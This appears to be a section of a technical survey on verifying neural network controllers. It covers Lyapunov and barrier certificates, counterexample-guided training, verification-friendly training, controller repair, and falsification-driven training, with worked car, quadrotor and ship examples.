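Sinha and colleagues argue that asking whether a car in city traffic can fail is uninformative, because another road user can always make a crash unavoidable. They consider the frequency of failures more important. This is a good reason to prefer an estimate of that frequency in such settings, but the estimate needs a probability for every condition, and they warn that wrong probabilities could cause overconfidence. A proof needs only the range of conditions, which is usually easier to justify.

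A controller with a proof is not always safer on a real machine than one with only a statistical guarantee. The linear quadrotor controller of Curcio and colleagues had a mathematical guarantee for a simplified model, but it failed on the real quadrotor when a large fan blew on it. Their neural controllers had only the statistical guarantee and completed the same course.

A proof becomes harder with more state variables, wider starting ranges and longer horizons, while a statistical bound requires more runs as the permitted failure rate falls. To bound the failure rate at one in a billion runs, a tester needs three billion runs without a failure, which would take almost a year at a hundredth of a second each.

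## Can controllers be changed so that proofs come within reach?

The tools described so far take a finished controller and follow its behavior over time. An engineer who is still designing the controller can also find a mathematical function that makes it unnecessary to follow that behavior, train the network so that tools can bound it tightly, or use each failure to correct the network. Most of the resulting proofs are for plants with two to six state variables.

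### Functions that replace the unrolled loop

A certificate is a function of the plant's state whose properties imply safety or stability for all time. The oldest kind is the Lyapunov function, which behaves like the energy of a pendulum with friction and falls along every run until the plant comes to rest. Let $f$ again advance the closed loop by one control period, and let the target be the state 0. A Lyapunov function $V$ for the region where $V(x) \le c$ satisfies

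$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0, \qquad V(f(x)) < V(x) \qquad \text{for every } x \ne 0 \text{ with } V(x) \le c$$

If $V$ and $f$ are continuous and the region is bounded, every run that starts in the region stays there and converges to the target. The last condition covers only one control period, but the state after that period is still in the region, so the same argument applies to the next period and the proof needs no time horizon.

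The turning square from earlier shows the advantage. Suppose the plant turns the state by 45 degrees in each period and shrinks it by 10 per cent. A tool that encloses the set of possible states in a new upright box at every step gets a box 11 times as wide as the original after ten steps, although the true set has shrunk to about a third of its size. Rotation does not change the function $V(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, and the shrinking reduces it by 19 per cent in every period, so one line of algebra proves stability for all time.

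For safety, the corresponding tool is a barrier function $B$, which separates the states that runs can reach from the unsafe ones:

$$B(x) \le 0 \text{ on the initial set}, \qquad B(x) > 0 \text{ on the unsafe set}, \qquad B(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(f(x)) \le 0$$

The set where $B(x) \le 0$ is an inductive invariant, meaning it contains the initial set and no run can leave it. These conditions cover only the moments when the controller updates, so the states in between need a separate check. In continuous time, it is enough for $B$ to decrease wherever it equals zero.

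Consider a car that approaches another car driving at constant speed. Let $p$ be the gap, $v$ the closing speed and $b = 5$ m/s² the strongest braking. The car needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to match the other's speed, which suggests the barrier function

$$B = \frac{v^2}{2b} - p$$

Under full braking $B$ stays constant, because the gap shrinks exactly as fast as the stopping distance. If the network holds an acceleration $a$ for a control period $T$, the third condition becomes, as long as the cars are still closing,

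$$\frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b} \;\le\; p - vT - \tfrac12 aT^2$$

Suppose $T = 0.1$ seconds and the closing speed is 10 m/s, which gives a stopping distance of 10 metres. At a gap of 12 metres the car may coast, because 11 metres remain after the period. At 10.5 metres it may not coast, because only 9.5 metres would remain, but full braking still satisfies the condition. A network that passes this test at every state with $B \le 0$ never causes a collision on a trip of any length.

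### Retraining from counterexamples

For most plants nobody knows a suitable function in advance, so researchers train one, often as a second neural network. Training samples states and penalises violations of the conditions. For a Lyapunov function, the penalty at a state $x$ is typically

$$\max\bigl(0,\; V(f(x)) - V(x) + \varepsilon\bigr)$$

with a small margin $\varepsilon$. Because $f$ includes the controller, the same penalty can adjust both networks. A verifier then checks the conditions over the whole region. If it finds a state that violates one of them, the program adds that state to the training data, trains again and repeats the check. The cycle ends when the verifier finds a proof, but nothing guarantees that it will end, since correcting one state can create a violation at another.

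A counterexample in this cycle is weaker evidence against the controller than one from a simulated run, because the fault may lie in the candidate. In the turning example, suppose the candidate is $V(x) = \max(|x_1|, |x_2|)$. The state $(1, 1)$ moves to $(0, 1.27)$, so $V$ rises and the check fails, although the loop is stable. The candidate's regions are upright boxes, and the turn carries a corner outside its box.

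In 2019, Chang, Roohi and Gao ran such a cycle with a solver that searches for violations, and certified controllers for small systems such as an inverted pendulum. In 2021, Dai, Landry and colleagues used integer programs to check controllers for a pendulum and for quadrotors in two and three dimensions, with a neural network in place of the plant's equations. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) replaced the solver in the training cycle with a fast gradient search for violations, and ran a full verifier, based on linear bounds and branch-and-bound, only at the end. Their examples include a quadrotor with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane, and controllers that must estimate the state from incomplete measurements.

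These three used different plant models, so the number of state variables alone is not enough to rank them. Progress has been slower in continuous time. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues judged that verification of learned barrier functions had not advanced beyond simple linear controllers, because it requires checking a network against nonlinear conditions, which few tools support.

### Separating the network from the plant

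The condition $B(f(x)) \le 0$ contains both the controller network and the plant, and few solvers handle both well. Zhou and Tripakis (2023) use a set of commands to split the check of an inductive invariant into two parts. One part proves that the network's command is in the set, and the other proves that every command in the set keeps the state inside the invariant.

In the car example, take the piece of the invariant where the gap is between 10.4 and 10.6 metres and the closing speed is between 9.9 and 10 m/s. The formula above shows that any braking between 3 and 5 m/s² satisfies the condition throughout this piece, which completes the plant part of the proof without analysing the network. An ordinary open-loop verifier can then check that the network's output stays in that range for these inputs. The algorithm finds the intermediate sets automatically, but someone still has to supply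 the candidate invariant. Zhou and Tripakis, who developed the algorithm, reported that it cut verification from hours to seconds in their case studies.

Teuber and colleagues obtain the permitted commands from a proof instead of a search over pieces. Their method starts from a statement in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that mix computation with continuous motion:

$$\text{start} \;\rightarrow\; \bigl[(\text{control};\, \text{motion})^*\bigr]\, \text{safe}$$

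The star means "repeat any number of times" and the square brackets mean "after every possible execution". The control part is the control envelope described earlier. A person proves the statement with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, usually by supplying an inductive invariant. A second tool, ModelPlex, then derives a formula that describes every permitted change of command. The open-loop query is

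$$\text{invariant} \;\rightarrow\; \text{the network's command satisfies the formula}$$

To justify transferring the safety proof from the envelope to the network, Teuber and colleagues describe the network as a program in the same logic. If the query holds, this program does only what the envelope allows.

For coasting, the barrier condition above requires $v^2/(2b) \le p - vT$, which is quadratic in $v$, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built Mosaic, a procedure that splits the query into simple ones with linear approximations and reasons exactly about regions where a counterexample seems to remain. Their tool N³V applies Mosaic to ReLU networks, but the theory also covers smooth neurons such as sigmoids.

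They proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios of the vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, which the competition checks for only ten seconds. In the unsafe scenarios, the tool listed every counterexample region. An engineer can use that list to retrain the controller or to decide where a fallback controller must take over, whereas a falsifier finds individual failures without showing how many remain.

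The query is stricter than safety in that it covers every state in the invariant, including states the loop never visits. A network can therefore violate the envelope in some states and still be safe when started from the actual initial set. A narrower invariant can remove such failures, but it requires its own proof.

### Training networks that tools can bound

The competition's navigation benchmark tests whether training can make a controller easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on sets of states. CROWN-Reach was only six times faster on the second controller, so CORA's 180-fold speedup partly reflects how CORA works. Sasaki and colleagues note that CORA could verify the standard controller only by recursive splitting.

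A tool can find two networks very different even when they compute exactly the same function. Suppose the desired command is $-0.5x$. One network computes it as

$$-0.5\max(0, x) + 0.5\max(0, -x)$$

A second network has two extra neurons, which both compute $\max(0, x)$ and enter the output with weights 10 and −10, so they cancel. For $x$ between −0.1 and 0.1, plain interval arithmetic puts the first network's command between −0.05 and 0.05, which is the exact range. For the second network it gives −1.05 to 1.05, because it treats the two extra neurons as if they varied independently. Both networks have the same loss in ordinary training, since they give the same command at every state.

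Set-based training takes a small set around each training state, computes an enclosure of the network's outputs for the whole set, and updates the weights using the entire enclosure. A typical penalty grows with the enclosure's width, which favours weights that keep the verifier's overestimation small and discourages commands that change steeply between nearby states.

A controller sometimes needs a steep response, for example to swerve around an obstacle, so the penalty could reduce its performance. Sasaki and colleagues report only the verification results, so the competition doesn't show whether it did. Both controllers avoid the obstacle and reach the goal from every state in the initial set, but one may take a longer path or use more control effort. One pair of networks is also too few to separate the effect of the training method from chance differences between training runs.

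Tian and colleagues change the network's inputs instead of its training penalty. Their method divides the state space into cells and inserts a layer that replaces each state variable with the limits of its interval. With cells 0.1 wide, the state (0.35, 0.25) reaches the rest of the network as the four numbers 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. Every state in a cell therefore produces the same command, which a verifier can compute exactly by running the network once, whatever the network's size or type of neuron. This avoids the large error intervals that grew in their earlier example.

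In each control period, the tool BBReach cuts the current boxes along the cell boundaries, looks up the command for each piece and computes where the plant moves it. The number of pieces would soon grow too large, so BBReach merges neighbouring boxes, which adds some over-approximation. In one comparison, it proved that a system reaches its goal and avoids the unsafe region, while the tools POLAR and Verisig 2.0 lost too much precision to finish. Those two tools analysed ordinary networks trained for the same task, so part of BBReach's advantage comes from having an easier controller to analyse.

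In tests on seven tasks with two to six state variables, networks with the extra layer earned rewards comparable to those of ordinary networks and took at most eight seconds longer to train. Average reward can hide rare failures, but here reachability analysis can be used to look for them. A more basic limit is that the controller cannot react to differences smaller than a cell. The CartPole benchmark requires holding the plant within 0.001 of zero, so the cells would have to be about that narrow, and covering the initial set alone would take 400 million of them.

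Training can also start from sets of states from which a safe route to the goal is known to exist. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) plan a single route to the goal and then compute a safe set of states around each point on it. From every state in one set, some permitted command leads into the next set despite any disturbance in the assumed range. They train the network to steer towards the centre of the next set. Its structure ensures that it stays within the command limits and outputs the planned command on the planned route.

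These sets prove that a suitable command exists, but not that the network will choose it. Xu and colleagues therefore finish with conformal prediction, which gives a statistical guarantee, and demonstrate the method on a simple car model. If an open-loop verifier could show that the network's command leads from each set into the next, the step-by-step argument used for inductive invariants would give a proof for the whole route.

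### Repairing a controller where its proof fails

When a proof fails, changing the command that led directly into the unsafe set may be too late to keep the system out of it. In the car example, a car that coasts towards the other at 10 m/s can no longer avoid a crash once the gap falls below 10 metres. With a control period of 0.1 seconds, the mistake happens about ten periods before the crash.

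ReachECO, the repair method of Kresse and colleagues, searches backwards for that earlier decision. It works on controllers that give one command per cell, as in abstraction-based training. It alternates between forward analysis, which follows the reachable boxes until one could become unsafe in the next period, and a search for another command at that point. If none works, it goes back one period and looks for a command that is safe for two periods, then for three, and so on.

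A successful search constrains the commands in certain cells. Each cell has only one command, so constraints from different failures can conflict. A solver therefore looks for a controller that satisfies them all and stays close to the original. If none exists, the search moves back further. Once the solver finds one, forward analysis resumes from the earliest step that the repair affects.

The tool also records losing states, where it has shown that no available command avoids a failure, and then treats them as unsafe. On cruise control with gaps of up to 30 metres, this cut the average time for analysis and repair from 163 to 29 seconds. With gaps of up to 100 metres, the search had to look 11 or more periods ahead. With 11 candidate commands per period, there could be $11^{11}$, or about 285 billion, sequences to check. Kresse and colleagues therefore allowed only full braking as a repair,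 which worked because full braking is always the safest choice in this problem.

They compared several ways of repairing cruise controllers at this larger size. Some methods used the exact set of losing states, which is known for this simple plant, while others used only the definition of a crash.

| Method | Given the losing states? | Proved safe afterwards? | Time | Commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
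| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8% |
| BBReach, with retraining on failures | yes | yes | 25 s | 97% |
| N³V, with retraining on failures | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| N³V, with an added patch network | yes | could not be checked | 88 s | 1% |
| ReachECO, full braking only | no | yes | 19 s | 13% |
| Further reinforcement learning (STLGym) | no | no | 47 s | 41% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the methods did not all start from the same controllers, and the patched network was safer to begin with. For the two methods without a proof, the time covers only the repair. Retraining changes far more of the controller than a local patch does, even though the retraining data included safe behaviour from the original controller. None of the controllers given further reinforcement learning was safe in every test run, and some lost much of their reward.

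ReachECO analyses the repaired controller again and returns it only if the analysis succeeds, so its proof rules out new violations of the checked requirement from the checked starting states. The controller stays unchanged outside the repaired cells. The proof does not cover other requirements, such as passenger comfort, or runs from other starting states. On cruise control, the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after the repair.

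In another test, a simulated car with the navigation benchmark's equations of motion showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 random runs, but forward analysis found a possible violation after three control periods. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof succeeded. The violation may have been a rare bug or a product of over-approximation, but the new commands pass the check in either case. Repair is therefore useful for "unknown" verdicts, though a tool may change a controller that had nothing wrong with it.

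Kresse and colleagues also certified three controllers for a spacecraft-docking task based on the competition's unsolved benchmark. For the controller with the most unsafe behaviour, the repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total. They trained these controllers themselves, in a form designed for cell-by-cell analysis, so their proofs do not settle the competition's claim about its own docking network.

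### Training on falsifying scenarios

Repair of this kind needs equations of motion and a controller divided into cells, whereas retraining on failures needs only a simulator and works with any network. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) train a ship's controller to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, which specify when a ship must give way. In each round of training, a search algorithm looks for manoeuvres by a second ship that make the current controller break a rule. These scenarios go into a pool of 1,024, which supplies the next training runs. The second ship must also obey the rules, so the controller's violations cannot result from rule-breaking on its part.

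The rules have the form "if an encounter occurs, give way in time", and a ship that never meets anyone satisfies them trivially. An ordinary robustness score mixes the encounter condition with the required response. Müller and colleagues separate them, so the search first steers the ships towards an encounter and only then looks for a wrong response from the controller.

They trained ten controllers with each of three search algorithms and ten without any search, and tested them on 10,000 random and 10,000 falsifying scenarios. The ranges below span the average results of the three algorithms. The rates for all scenarios are calculated from the reported compliance.

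| Test | Ordinary training | Training on falsifying scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios: reaches the goal | 75% | 44–47% |
| Random scenarios: gets into an encounter | 21% | 33–38% |
| Random scenarios: obeys the rule in an encounter | 78% | 89–90% |
| Random scenarios: breaks a rule, all scenarios | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% |
| Falsifying scenarios: obeys the rule in an encounter | 36% | 72–73% |
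| Falsifying scenarios: breaks a rule, all scenarios | 42% | 13% |

The controllers clearly learned to give way more reliably, but on random scenarios the share of runs with a violation hardly fell, because the new controllers got into encounters more often. They also reached the goal much less often within the 20-minute runs. The gain on falsifying scenarios was large, but it may have been inflated because these scenarios came from the pools on which the new controllers had trained. On the other hand, Müller and colleagues had tuned the training settings for the ordinary controllers, which put the new ones at a disadvantage.

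The lower goal rate is a new weakness, though not a safety violation. It may come more from the choice of rewards than from the falsifying scenarios, because the controllers learned to make wide evasive turns, and a different balance of rewards might have kept more of the original performance. The method does not prove that violations have stopped, and at least one encounter in ten still ends in a violation. Müller and colleagues suggest adding a provably safe fallback controller that takes over when the network proposes a command that breaks a rule.

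### How the remaining check grows

A proof that uses a certificate doesn't depend on the time horizon, but it still requires a check over a whole region of states. As with splitting the initial set, the number of pieces to check multiplies with every added variable. Branch-and-bound reduces this number by splitting finely only where the bounds are loose, but in the worst case the number still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

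The region a certificate must cover may also have more dimensions than the initial set of a bounded proof. In the competition's quadrotor benchmark, six of the 12 variables start at exactly zero, so a tool that follows the loop never has to split them. A certificate must hold wherever the runs can go. The quadrotor's angles and rates change as soon as it moves, so the region generally has to extend in all 12 dimensions.

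Lyapunov functions are harder to verify near the target, where $V$ is almost zero and can fall only slightly. If the loop halves its state in each period and $V(x) = x^2$, then $V$ falls by $0.75x^2$ per period. A verifier whose bounds are off by 0.01 cannot confirm the decrease for any $x$ within 0.115 of the target, so it has to split that region into ever smaller pieces. Researchers often exclude a small neighbourhood of the target and prove only that runs reach it, or treat it separately with linearised equations.

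The same growth affects both ReachECO's forward analysis and its search for repairs. The three plants in its experiments have two or four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues call scaling to higher dimensions the most important challenge ahead.
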